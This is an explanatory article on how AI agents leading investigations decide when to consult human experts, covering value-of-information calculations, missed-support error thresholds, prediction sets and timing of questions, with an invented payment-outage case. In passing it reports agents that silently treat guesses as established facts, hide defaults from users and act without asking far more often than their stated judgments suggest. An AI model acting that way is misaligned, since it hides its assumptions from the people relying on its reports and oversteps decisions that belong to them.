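# AI agents that consult human experts during investigations

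## What it means for an agent to lead an investigation and consult people

An AI agent is a system that chooses its own steps and uses tools, such as log searches and database queries, to carry out a task. Some agents now lead investigations, choosing which evidence to collect next as they look for the reason an online service has failed, signs of an intruder in a network, or the illness behind a set of symptoms. They still depend on people because some of the information they need isn't written down, some of it takes experience to interpret, and the decision about what to do often belongs to a specific person.

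ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the international standard for inquiries into aircraft accidents, describes an investigation as a process that includes "the gathering and analysis of information, the drawing of conclusions" and the determination of causes. The purpose of these investigations is to prevent further accidents. More broadly, an investigation is a search for what happened or what is true, in which the investigator gathers evidence and tests hypotheses against it. A finding is an observation traceable to a source, such as a log line or a patient's answer. A hypothesis is a possible explanation still being tested, and a conclusion is the statement that one explanation is accepted and may be acted on.

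An investigation takes time because the evidence of a failure often turns up far from its cause. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in the running of online services, describes a typical chain of events. A new release keeps objects in memory without limit, the service slows down, the programs that call it retry, and the retries add so much traffic that response times exceed the agreed maximum. A restart may bring response times down for a while, but it leaves the fault in place and changes the evidence for whoever investigates next.

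Meta runs an agent that investigates incidents. Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Diviner* that it has supported several thousand of these investigations. In the cases they scored, it found the exact root cause 45% of the time and a useful causal direction 60% of the time. The engineers who own each service supply much of the agent's expertise in advance by writing their diagnostic checks as procedures it can run. During an incident, people have to supply any expertise that wasn't written down beforehand, and they decide on the remedy.

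### When people support the machine

In older decision support, a model advises and a person decides: a doctor looks at a risk score and then chooses a treatment. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, describe how agents reverse these roles, and the reversal changes the economics. A model's advice was cheap to get and often wrong. A person's help is expensive, in effort and in waiting time, but can be reliable. (It is not always reliable, and an agent has to allow for that too.)

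The reversal also changes which uncertainty matters. If an agent is very unsure of something that no available person could settle, a question is wasted. An agent can also be sure and wrong, as in Kiyani and colleagues' example of one that confidently classes a patient with Alzheimer's disease as healthy and asks nobody, although a clinician could have supplied further tests that lead to the right diagnosis. The agent's confidence alone is therefore a poor guide to whether it should ask, which depends on whether this person's help would improve this result.

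*Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in treating the person as a resource. Its agent plans the work and calls on a human the same way it calls on software. The paper starts from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that having people and AI work together tends to help where people are better at the task, but often makes results worse where the AI is better. Tang and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from leaving the coordination to the person. They had 32 participants either plan trips or write story outlines, once with the agent leading and once the usual way, with the person leading and calling on the AI. Performance was better when the agent led, and in trip planning the participants also reported less effort. This is encouraging, but the tasks were quite different from investigating an incident at a bank, because the participants were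 authorities on their own tastes and nobody had to work out what was true.

Leading an investigation means controlling its course. ICAO's standard makes an "investigator-in-charge" responsible for organising, conducting and controlling the inquiry. An agent in this role decides what to query next and whom to ask. It doesn't need the power to act on the result. Of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, only two could change anything in a running service.

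### An invented case

In an invented example, a payments service starts refusing 4% of card payments at 09:00. A software release went out at 08:40, and at 08:50 someone changed a fraud rule, one of the rules the service uses to block suspicious payments. The agent leading the investigation can read the logs and the release history, but only people know whether the rule change was intended. From the logs and history, the agent gives the release a 0.6 probability of being the cause and the rule change 0.4.

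The agent loses 50 minutes if it names the wrong cause and 5 minutes for each question it asks. It can ask three people: the on-call engineer, who is on duty for failures of any kind; the service owner, who is responsible for the payments service; and a fraud analyst.

### Information, judgement and authority

Tang and colleagues sort what a person can contribute into capabilities, information and authority. The capabilities they list include creativity and physical action, which matter less to most investigations than judgement does, so it is more useful here to divide contributions into information, judgement and authority.

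Information means facts that the agent can't find in any record. *The Conversations Beneath the Code* (2026) gives an example in which an engineer asks an agent to set up a scheduling program in a new computing region. Some of the settings are in the code, and the agent can read others off the running machines. Only the team that enlarged the system the previous Tuesday knows the rest. The task succeeds if the engineer has just come from a meeting about that change and mentions it. Otherwise, the agent takes the documented settings as current, because an outdated record looks just like a current one, and the task fails, perhaps without anyone noticing.

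An agent often cannot tell at first whether a missing fact is written down. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this uncertainty mathematically. In the model, the agent can search the records, ask a person, or work on other parts of the task. Each failed search makes it more likely that the fact is not in the records and that only a person can supply it.

Judgement concerns what the evidence means. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a query that finds no matching records counts against a hypothesis only if it covered the right system and period and had permission to read the data. A query that timed out is not evidence either way. Engineers can write down rules like these, but other interpretations depend on experience with a particular system. In the payments case, the refusals began twenty minutes after the release, and someone who has watched many releases of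 that service may know whether such a delay is normal.

Authority is the right to decide, and it differs from the other two. An agent that has found a fact for itself no longer needs to ask for it, but more evidence never removes the need for authority. Zhao and colleagues write that further observations can reduce a model's uncertainty but "cannot relax policy or permission constraints". If withdrawing a release requires the service owner's consent, an agent that is 99% sure the release was to blame still needs that consent.

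### Consultation, clarification, approval and deferral

An expert is anyone with information, judgement or authority that the investigation needs, whatever their job title. A consultation is a question the agent asks an expert during the investigation. Agents also turn to people for other reasons, and those exchanges are easy to confuse with consultations.

| Type of request | What the agent wants from the person | Example from the payments case |
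|---|---|---|
| Consultation | A fact or a judgement that bears on the investigation | Was the 08:50 change to the fraud rule intended? |
| Clarification | What the instructions mean | Does the task cover slow payments as well as refused ones? |
| Approval | Permission for a particular action | May the agent withdraw the 08:40 release? |
| Deferral | The whole decision | Which of the two changes caused the refusals? Please decide. |

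Clarification differs from consultation because it asks what a person wants. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that is working on a daily sales report and has to ask which time zone to use for the start and end of each day. Whatever the person who wants the report replies is correct, whereas an expert who explains why payments are failing can be mistaken.

The difference between asking for approval and asking for a fact has been studied most closely. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios, each with a proposed action, and let them act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. An agent that asks which of two files the user means needs a fact, while one that asks whether it may permanently delete a file needs permission. A test that counts both as "asking" can't show which need a model missed. A plain "yes" settled 97.5% of the simple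 permission questions but was far less reliable when a question mixed permission with something else. In the payments example, the agent might tell the on-call engineer that the rule change looks accidental and ask to reverse it. The engineer may well say yes without knowing whether the change was an accident, which would leave the agent without the fact it needed.

People also find these lines hard to draw. Three computer science students labelled Pochampally's scenarios. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.54 on whether the agent should act at all and 0.44 on which of the four responses was right.

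In machine learning, "learning to defer" means that a policy either uses the model's own prediction or hands the case to an expert and uses the expert's answer unchanged, as *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) sets out. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows that this can leave out useful information. Suppose a model sees a patient's vital signs and a doctor has heard the patient's history. Under deferral, one of them decides without the other's evidence. If the doctor passes on the history instead, a single prediction can use both, and for some patterns of data it beats even the best possible rule for deferring. Similarly, in the payments case, a fraud analyst who has to name the cause alone may never have seen the logs, while the agent has the logs but can't tell whether anyone meant to change the rule. Deferral makes more sense where the expert can see everything the agent sees, or where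 the decision is the expert's to make anyway.

### From shared initiative to a tool for asking

The idea that software should weigh whether to ask the user is older than language models. In 1999, user-interface researchers disagreed over whether to build agents that act for users or better controls that users operate themselves. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz argued for combining the two and set out twelve principles for doing so. One is to use dialogue to resolve key uncertainties, while considering the risk of bothering the user needlessly. Others are to time services to the user's attention, to limit the harm from wrong guesses, and to do less, but correctly, when the system is unsure.

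Horvitz's test case was LookOut, a program that read incoming email and offered to make appointments. A classifier, trained at first on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead, whichever had the highest expected value for the user. This amounts to setting thresholds on that probability. If the user didn't answer a question, LookOut apologised and disappeared. Its questions were all clarifications, because they were about what the user wanted.

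Research on "adjustable autonomy" studied how agents hand over decisions, which is now called deferral. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe 2011, first published in 2002) describes software assistants that rescheduled meetings and ordered lunch for a research group at the University of Southern California. In an early version, each assistant made one rigid choice, either to decide alone or to hand the decision to its user and wait. This failed badly because users did not always reply and colleagues were waiting too. The replacement planned a sequence of steps. The assistant might try to decide, then tell the others that the meeting would start late, then pass the decision to its user.

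Work in robotics came closer to consultation. In *Robot, asker of questions*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003) had a remotely driven robot ask its driver for help with perception, such as whether it could fit through a gap shown on its camera. They described the human as a resource for the robot two decades before Tang and colleagues did.

Agents now come with a tool for asking users questions. Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude describes one called AskUserQuestion and distinguishes it from requests for permission to use another tool, though both pause the agent until the application returns a response. Each call contains one to four questions, with two to four options per question. Claude writes the options, so the user can't suggest a cause Claude hasn't thought of unless the developer adds a free-text box. The standard example, a choice between databases for a new project, is again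 a clarification. The question goes to whoever is using the application, so a developer who wants the agent to consult a fraud analyst in another department has to build a way to reach them.

### Guessing in silence and asking about everything

An agent that lacks a fact can go wrong by proceeding as if it had it. *AgentHabit* (2026), a classification of how agents behave on everyday tasks, separates agents that point out their assumptions from agents that treat unsupported information as established. Only the first kind gives the reader a chance to object. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an agent that fills a gap with a default value makes a decision for the user without the user seeing it. In the payments case, a report that named the release as the cause and left out the fraud rule would hide from readers that the agent had put the odds at six to four.

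Kiyani and colleagues measure this failure as the missed-support error, which is how often the agent acts alone when help would have materially improved its output. This error rate is hard to observe because the only way to find out whether help would have mattered is to get it.

An agent that asks about everything has a missed-support error of zero but is close to useless. It also wears out the people it depends on. In a small study, Fong and colleagues watched eight volunteers drive their robot and artificially triggered some of its questions. One volunteer got tired of the questions and ignored the robot until it refused to move. Another, asked for a safe temperature limit, set it "really high so I won't be bothered again". That was worse than no answer, because it gave the robot a safety limit that nobody had thought about.

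The same agent can ask too little in some situations and too much in others. The weakest model in Pochampally's comparison acted in 59% of the scenarios where most of the students would have held back, and held back in 26% of those where they would have acted. Such a model asks in the wrong places, so making it more cautious across the board would lower the first figure but raise the second. Pochampally also gave the models some of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools, and all ten stopped to ask less often than when they only had to judge a proposed action. For one of them, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The scenarios were everyday chores with files, calendars and purchases, and models may behave differently in an investigation. Even so, a model's own account of when it would ask is weak evidence of what it will do during an incident.

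## Deciding whether a question is worth asking

If the agent in the payments case has to act alone, it will name the release, which it considers the more likely cause. It has a 0.4 chance of being wrong, and a wrong answer wastes 50 minutes, so its expected loss is 0.4 × 50 = 20 minutes. Now suppose it can ask someone who is right 90% of the time. Relying on that person's answer leaves an expected loss of 0.1 × 50 = 5 minutes, and asking takes another 5, so the total is 10 minutes and the agent should ask. If the only person available is right 65% of the time, the expected loss from errors is 0.35 × 50 = 17.5 minutes, and asking brings the total to 22.5. That is worse than acting alone, so the agent should not ask.

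### The value of an answer

Decision theorists call the expected improvement from an answer, before subtracting the cost of getting it, the value of information. For a question to an expert, it is the value of asking. In the payments case it is 15 minutes for the person who is right 90% of the time and 2.5 minutes for the one who is right 65% of the time. Since a question costs 5 minutes, it pays to ask anyone who is right more than 70% of the time. (The agent has to estimate that percentage, which is a problem in itself.)

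An upper limit on an answer's value is easier to find. *Value of Information* (2017), a statistics paper on research design, defines the expected value of perfect information as the expected loss from deciding now minus the expected loss from deciding while knowing the truth. No real answer can be worth more than that. In the payments case, an infallible expert would save 20 minutes, so the agent could rule out a question that took 25 minutes without estimating anyone's reliability.

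Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, a different paper with the same short title, turn the idea into a procedure for language models. The model lists the possible explanations with a probability for each and works out the best decision on those probabilities. For each question it might ask, it then imagines each possible answer, revises the probabilities, and works out the best decision again. The value of a question q is

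value(q) = expected result of the best decision after the answer − expected result of the best decision now.

The agent asks the question whose value exceeds its cost by the most. If no question's value exceeds its cost, the agent commits to a decision.

In the payments case, someone who is right 90% of the time will blame the rule change with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. That answer would raise the agent's probability for the rule change from 0.4 to 0.86, and the agent would change its conclusion. If the person were right only 55% of the time, the same answer would raise the probability only to 0.45. The answer would carry a little information but be worth nothing, because the agent would name the release whatever the person said.

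The agent's uncertainty alone doesn't settle whether it should ask. If a problem has two equally likely causes but the team would switch payments to a backup system in either case, the agent has no reason to ask which cause it was. Asking can still be worthwhile when the agent is 95% sure, if a wrong conclusion would lose the team 500 minutes. Acting alone would then lose 25 minutes on average. Asking someone who is right 99% of the time would take 5 minutes and reduce the average loss from wrong conclusions to 5, for a total of 10.

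*Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026) uses a shortcut to decide when an agent should request a critique of its next step. It multiplies the chance that the agent is wrong by the chance that help corrects it and by the gain from the correction. For the person who is right 90% of the time, this gives 0.4 × 0.9 × 50 = 18 minutes. The true figure is 15, because the shortcut leaves out the 0.6 × 0.1 × 50 = 3 minutes lost when the agent was right and the person talks it into an error. The shortcut therefore works only if help rarely spoils a right answer. For a weaker adviser, who is right 65% of the time, it gives 13 minutes, more than enough to justify a question, when the true value is only 2.5.

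### Missed support and the threshold rule

Few organisations can estimate, in minutes, the harm from every error and the burden of every question. Kiyani and colleagues instead use a single tolerance, the share of worthwhile requests for help that the agent may fail to make.

In their model, the agent receives a case x and produces an unsupported output, y₀, which is what it would deliver on its own. If it asks for help, it produces a supported output, y₁. An indicator g equals 1 if help materially improved the result and 0 if it didn't. For a diagnosis, g is 1 only when y₀ is wrong and y₁ is right. The value of support is the probability of that improvement, given the case and the agent's own output:

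val(x, y₀) = P(g = 1 | x, y₀).

The missed-support error is P(the agent acts alone | g = 1), the probability that the agent acts alone when help would have made a difference. The optimisation problem is to minimise the support rate, which is how often the agent asks for help, while keeping the missed-support error at or below a chosen level ε.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy is to ask whenever the value of support is above a threshold τ. This is because every request adds the same amount to the support rate, but some are more likely than others to catch a case where help matters. The agent can therefore meet the tolerance with the fewest requests by starting where that chance is highest and working downwards until it catches enough of the cases where help matters.

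In a hypothetical example, a team has 100 incidents. Help has a 0.9 chance of making a difference in 20 of them, a 0.4 chance in 30, and a 0.04 chance in 50, so it would be expected to matter in 18 + 12 + 2 = 32 incidents. If the team tolerates a missed-support error of 10%, the agent must ask in 28.8 of those 32 on average. It can do this by asking in all 20 incidents with a 0.9 chance, which covers 18, and in 27 of the 30 with a 0.4 chance, chosen at random, which covers the other 10.8. That takes 47 questions, compared with 90 if the agent chose among all 100 incidents at random.

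For simplicity, the formulation counts every question the same, whether it takes a minute or an afternoon, and every improvement the same, whatever its size. Kiyani and colleagues leave these differences to future work. The formulation also ignores harm. In the payments case, the person who is right 65% of the time has a 0.26 chance of correcting the agent and a 0.21 chance of misleading it, but the value of support is still 0.26. A builder whose experts are often wrong should use a measure that subtracts the harm.

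### Learning the threshold on the job

In practice the agent doesn't know the value of support, so Kiyani and colleagues' online algorithm uses a score between 0 and 1 that estimates it, and adjusts the threshold as cases come in. The user sets a target α for the missed-support error.

1. The agent produces its own output, and the algorithm computes the score.
2. If the score reaches the current threshold, the agent asks for help. If the score is lower, the agent still asks with a small fixed probability μ.
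3. If the agent doesn't ask, it delivers its own output. The threshold stays where it is, because the case has provided no evidence about whether help would have mattered.
4. If the agent asks and help makes no difference, the threshold also stays where it is. If help does make a difference, the algorithm moves the threshold.
5. The algorithm uses the result to improve the score for later cases.

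The rule for moving the threshold in step 4 is

new threshold = old threshold − (η / p) × (m − α).

Here η is a step size, and p is the probability that the agent would ask in this case. If the score was below the threshold, m is 1 − p; otherwise it is 0. Suppose η is 0.01, α is 0.2 and μ is 0.1. When help makes a difference in a high-scoring case, the threshold rises by 0.002, so the agent will ask slightly less often. When a random check finds a low-scoring case in which help made a difference, the threshold falls by 0.07. The drop is large partly because the agent checks only one low-scoring case in ten, so each miss it finds represents about ten misses.

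The agent needs the random questions because without them it would get feedback only on cases above the threshold. Every useful answer there would raise the threshold, and nothing could lower it again. The agent would ask less and less and never observe what it was missing. The drawback of random questions is that experts sometimes have to answer ones that were scored as not worth asking.

A theorem guarantees that the missed-support error stays close to the target, whichever cases arrive and in whatever order, but the guarantee is loose when there are few cases. With μ at 0.1, η at 0.05 and 95% confidence, the formula allows the error to exceed the target by about 6 percentage points after 100,000 cases in which help would have mattered. After 1,000 such cases it allows about 69 points, which is too loose to be useful. A company with a few hundred serious incidents a year would have to rely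 on the algorithm's behaviour in experiments, where the error settled near the target much sooner.

The algorithm also needs feedback on whether the helper's input improved the output, but in an incident, the team may not learn the true cause for days. Kiyani and colleagues suggest that any change in the output can count as an improvement when the helper is reliable. With an unreliable helper, this would reward the agent for being misled.

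### Four experiments with simulated help

Kiyani and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with three models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, all well behind current ones. No person helped in any task. In medical diagnosis, help meant further symptoms and test results from the dataset's patient records. In answering questions about tables, it meant running database queries. In planning household chores, a simulated resident supplied facts about the home. In competition mathematics, DeepSeek, a stronger model, played the expert and gave hints.

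For comparison, each model first decided for itself when to ask. The table shows the results for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The last column, calculated from the support rate, gives the missed-support error of an agent that asks equally often but chooses cases at random.

| Task | Help made a difference | Agent asked for help | Missed-support error | Error when asking at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 34.1% | 47.1% | 52.8% | 52.9% |
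| Questions about tables | 19.0% | 45.7% | 42.5% | 54.3% |
| Household planning | 51.4% | 63.2% | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Mathematics | 4.2% | 65.4% | 14.3% | 34.6% |

In diagnosis, the model asked more often than it needed to and still missed over half of the cases where the answer would have helped. It would have done just as well by asking at random, at the same rate. Qwen's choices in household planning and mathematics were no better than chance either. Gemini chose better than chance in mathematics, but it asked for help with 65% of the problems when help changed the outcome in only 4%.

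Kiyani and colleagues then set the algorithm's target to the missed-support error each model had reached alone, so that the methods differed only in how often they asked for help. They tried three kinds of score. The first learned from the text of the case which kinds of problem benefit from help, and with it the algorithm asked less often than the model did alone in all 12 combinations of model and task. The second started from the model's own estimate of whether help would change its answer and learned to correct it, which reduced requests in 11 of the 12. The third used that estimate uncorrected. It was erratic and sometimes led to far more requests than the model made alone. In the tables and mathematics tasks, Gemini gave similar estimates whether or not help turned out to matter.

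For diagnosis with Gemini, a score based only on the patient's initial description worked as well as one that also used the model's answer. If this holds for incidents, an agent could decide, before spending time on its own analysis, whether it needs a person. But it would need a record of past cases to learn from, and a new kind of failure has none.

The results also show that the value of support leaves out cases where help turns a right diagnosis into a wrong one. Help corrected Qwen's diagnosis in 10.6% of cases, but its overall accuracy fell from 37.4% to 36.9%, so the extra information must have made a right diagnosis wrong in about 11% of cases. By the missed-support measure, Qwen should have asked more often, even though asking every time did not improve its accuracy.

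Any published figure for missed support also depends on what counts as a material improvement. In household planning, the same behaviour by Gemini gave an error of 34% if any improvement in the plan counted and 51% if the supported plan had to reach a fixed standard.

### Rules based on the agent's own confidence

A simpler rule is to ask whenever the agent's stated confidence is below a fixed level. Dong and colleagues compared such rules with their value-of-information procedure. One test mixed two games in which an agent asked yes-or-no questions to identify one of 100 animals, for 1 point, or one of 15 diseases, for 10 points. With a penalty of 0.01 points per question, the value-of-information agent scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for an agent using the best confidence level they found. A single level doesn't suit both games because the same gain in accuracy is worth ten times as much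 in the disease game. Across four kinds of task, the procedure matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested agents that ask simulated users clarifying questions. They compared an agent that uses the value of information with two methods that aim to reduce uncertainty. One method kept asking until the agent's uncertainty fell below a set level, and the other picked the questions expected to reduce uncertainty most, allowing for message length. With GPT-5.4-mini, the two uncertainty methods gave answers of similar quality to the value-of-information agent's but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. The value-of-information agent also asked less when the user could easily correct its answer afterwards. An investigating agent could likewise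 ask less when the team can easily reverse its remedy.

Both procedures look only one question ahead, so they assign no value to a question, such as who approved the change to the fraud rule, whose answer merely reveals what to ask next. In an investigation, that can be the most useful question to ask.

Calculating the value of information doesn't protect an agent that is confident and wrong, either. The formula is correct, but it uses the agent's own probabilities. Suppose the agent in the payments case gives the release a probability of 0.97 when the evidence supports only 0.6. A rule to ask when confidence is below 90% won't trigger a question. The calculation won't either, because the value of asking comes out as 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 minutes, less than the 5 minutes a question takes.

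More reasoning doesn't seem to fix this. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let ordinary reasoning agents decide when to ask, the agents asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort went up. They appeared to spend the extra effort on composing a better answer, and little of it on considering whether a question would help. A more promising approach is to make the model report different kinds of doubt separately. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that prompting a model for both its confidence in the action and its uncertainty about the request improves the model's decisions about when to seek clarification.

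### Uncertainty about what is missing

*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) calculates uncertainty from the inputs of the tool the agent is about to use, so that it depends less on the model's own confidence. A flight-booking tool, for example, needs a date, a destination and a class of travel. If the user has specified a value for an input, that value gets a probability of 1. If the user hasn't and there are four possible values, each gets a probability of one quarter, even if the model rates one as much more likely. Multiplying the probabilities across inputs gives a probability for every complete set of values.

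The method scores a question by its expected value of perfect information, here the expected probability of the best candidate after the answer minus the probability of the best candidate now. It subtracts a penalty for each earlier question about the same item, and the agent stops asking when the best remaining question scores too low relative to the probability of the best candidate. On ambiguous requests with simulated users, the agent covered 7 to 39% more of what the user wanted than the alternatives did, while asking 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions. The calculation can also serve as a reward in training.

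This guards against one form of false confidence, in which a model fills a gap with a plausible guess. It fails if the model wrongly treats a value as specified, because a value with probability 1 leaves nothing to ask about. It also can't produce a question about a possibility missing from the list of candidates, and in an investigation, no tool definition lists every cause of failed payments. The score also doesn't depend on the stakes. In the payments case, a perfect answer would raise the probability of the best candidate from 0.6 to 1, a gain of 0.4 whether a mistake would waste a minute or a day.

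### Prediction sets

Another approach is to measure how wrong the model's confidence has been in the past and correct for it. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) does this for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In its system, KnowNo, a language model proposes four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model scores each option. The robot drops the low-scoring options and acts if only one is left, but if several are left, it shows them to a person, who picks one.

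Conformal prediction sets the cut-off. Ren and colleagues collected 400 example scenarios, labelled the correct option in each, and looked at the scores the model gave to those correct options. Suppose the correct option scored at least 0.3 in 90% of the scenarios. A robot that keeps every option scoring 0.3 or more will then keep the correct one about 90% of the time. The exact formula adds a small correction for the limited number of examples. If the model is often confident and wrong in the examples, the cut-off falls, so the robot keeps more options and asks more often. For tasks with several steps, the method uses the lowest score the model gave to any correct step in the sequence.

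With a cut-off of 0.3, the rule keeps both causes in the payments case, at 0.6 and 0.4, so the agent asks. If the agent gives the release 0.97, the rule keeps only the release and nobody sees the alternative. The guarantee permits this in up to 10% of cases on average, so errors can be concentrated in one type of incident while the overall rate stays within the limit.

The guarantee also requires new scenarios to come from the same distribution as the examples, and it assumes that the person always picks the correct option if it is there. Incidents satisfy neither condition well, because software changes from week to week, which brings failures unlike those in the calibration set, and engineers make mistakes. Even within robotics, *Introspective Planning* (2024) found that KnowNo sometimes acted when it should have asked and sometimes asked unnecessarily. Having the model write an explanation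 before the calibration step produced more precise sets.

Prediction sets share a weakness with confidence thresholds. A set with two options triggers a question even if the choice between them doesn't matter or the person asked doesn't know which is right.

### When errors are irreversible

The methods so far tolerate some rate of error, which may be unacceptable if a single mistake can wipe a database or injure a patient. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a long series of situations. In each one, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances is the agent's chance of getting through the whole series without one. The agent never observes these chances and learns only from the mentor.

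The first result is that, in general, an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case if the share of situations in which it asks shrinks towards zero as the series gets longer. This holds even if its mentor would never cause one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own correct action. An answer about one region gives no information about another, so an agent that rarely asks must guess in most of them. Each wrong guess may carry only a tiny risk, but the risks compound. A one-in-a-thousand risk taken 5,000 times leaves less than a 1% chance of avoiding disaster.

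The positive result needs extra assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy, which doesn't have to be the best one.
- What the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Precisely, the loss in the chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.
- The agent can measure how far a new situation is from those it has already asked about.
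- The agent knows a family of policies that includes the mentor's, and the family is simple enough to learn. It must have either finite Littlestone dimension, in which case the situations may be arbitrary, or finite VC dimension, in which case the situations must come from distributions that aren't too concentrated in any one region. (Both dimensions are standard measures of how complicated a family of rules is.)

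Under these assumptions, the share of situations in which Plaut and colleagues' algorithm asks the mentor approaches zero as the series grows. So does the gap between the algorithm's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's. The algorithm predicts what the mentor would do and follows that prediction in familiar situations. It asks when a situation is too far from every earlier question that led to the same action. Like Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, it also occasionally asks at random to check its predictions.

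In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to settings where each action affects what happens next, some changes are permanent, and the agent never gets to start again. The agent must do useful work as well as stay safe. They prove that its average reward per step approaches the mentor's while its rate of asking still falls towards zero. The proof also assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment, and that following the mentor's advice from a similar state leads to similar consequences.

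The rate of asking can fall very slowly. The bound on the number of questions grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of features that describe a situation. With ten features and a million decisions, ignoring constants, the bound still allows the agent to ask more than half the time. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of similarity, and recognising unfamiliar situations reliably is an open problem.

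The assumption of full visibility also fails in an investigation, because the agent is investigating what it can't yet see. The trigger is still useful, though. An agent that asks when a case is unlike its earlier ones can catch some errors that a confidence rule would miss, because a case can be unfamiliar even when the agent is sure of its answer. The trigger fails when a new fault looks like an old one. In the payments case, if earlier releases had caused refusals with the same error messages, the agent would treat the incident as familiar and blame the 08:40 release without asking anyone about the fraud rule.

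## Choosing the moment to ask

The value of asking falls as an investigation goes on. Suppose that, in the payments case, the 50 minutes lost to a wrong conclusion are minutes the agent spends examining the wrong change. An infallible expert who answers at the start still saves 20 minutes on average. Once the agent has spent 30 minutes on the release, the same answer can save only the 20 minutes that remain, or 0.4 × 20 = 8 on average. After 40 minutes it saves 4, which is less than the 5 minutes a question takes. (For simplicity, this assumes that examining the release leaves the agent's odds at six to four.)

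An agent can also ask too soon. At 09:01 the payments agent may not have opened the release history yet. If it asks the on-call engineer what changed that morning, it interrupts them for a fact it would have found a minute later.

### How quickly an answer loses its value

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this decline in the value of an answer. They start from the bound that an answer at time t is worth at most its value at the start multiplied by 1 − C(t), where C(t) is the share of the agent's actions that depended on the missing information. They count this share over the actions taken so far, which is too strict, because if an agent's first action depended on the goal, an answer right after it would be worth nothing. The bound makes more sense if the share is of all the actions in the task. Either way, it implies that an answer about a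 missing goal loses value quickly, since the goal shapes almost every step, while an answer about a missing input, such as the location of a file, loses value more slowly because the input affects only some steps.

To test this, Gulati and colleagues used 84 task variants, each with part of the instructions removed. The missing part was a goal, an input, a constraint or context. A scripted message supplied it after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model needed with complete instructions. The agents could not ask for it earlier. The researchers also ran every task with complete instructions and with no clarification. They made three attempts in each condition, for 6,048 runs in total.

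The tasks came from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (short jobs with online tools), SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software) and TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated firm). The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on MCP-Atlas only, DeepSeek V3.2. All date from late 2025 and are well behind current ones. The figures in the table give the share of cases in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded, where a case is one task variant with one model.

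| When the information arrived | MCP-Atlas, goal | MCP-Atlas, input | MCP-Atlas, constraint | SWE-Bench Pro, goal | SWE-Bench Pro, input | SWE-Bench Pro, constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (complete instructions) | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
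| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Never (no clarification) | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal after the first action or two was almost as good as knowing it from the start. When clarification came 30% of the way through, about three quarters of the benefit was lost, and from 70% the agents did no better than with no clarification. One task asked for data "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis", and the models defaulted to JSON. When a clarification halfway through specified CSV, which spreadsheets can open, two of three models had to throw away three to five actions. When it came 90% of the way through, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

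Gulati and colleagues conclude that a question about an input can wait until about halfway through a task. Most of the support comes from SWE-Bench Pro. The evidence on MCP-Atlas is thin, since clarification at 50% beats no clarification by three percentage points, or about one case in 28. Still, agents can make up for some missing inputs by exploring. For example, an agent that doesn't know which database table holds the customer records can list the tables and look.

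Telling agents about a missing constraint improved success only on SWE-Bench Pro. The success rate there was 0.81 for agents told early, 0.68 for those told 90% of the way through the task, and 0.56 for those never told. On MCP-Atlas, agents succeeded at a rate of only 0.12 even with complete instructions, so clarification could not help.

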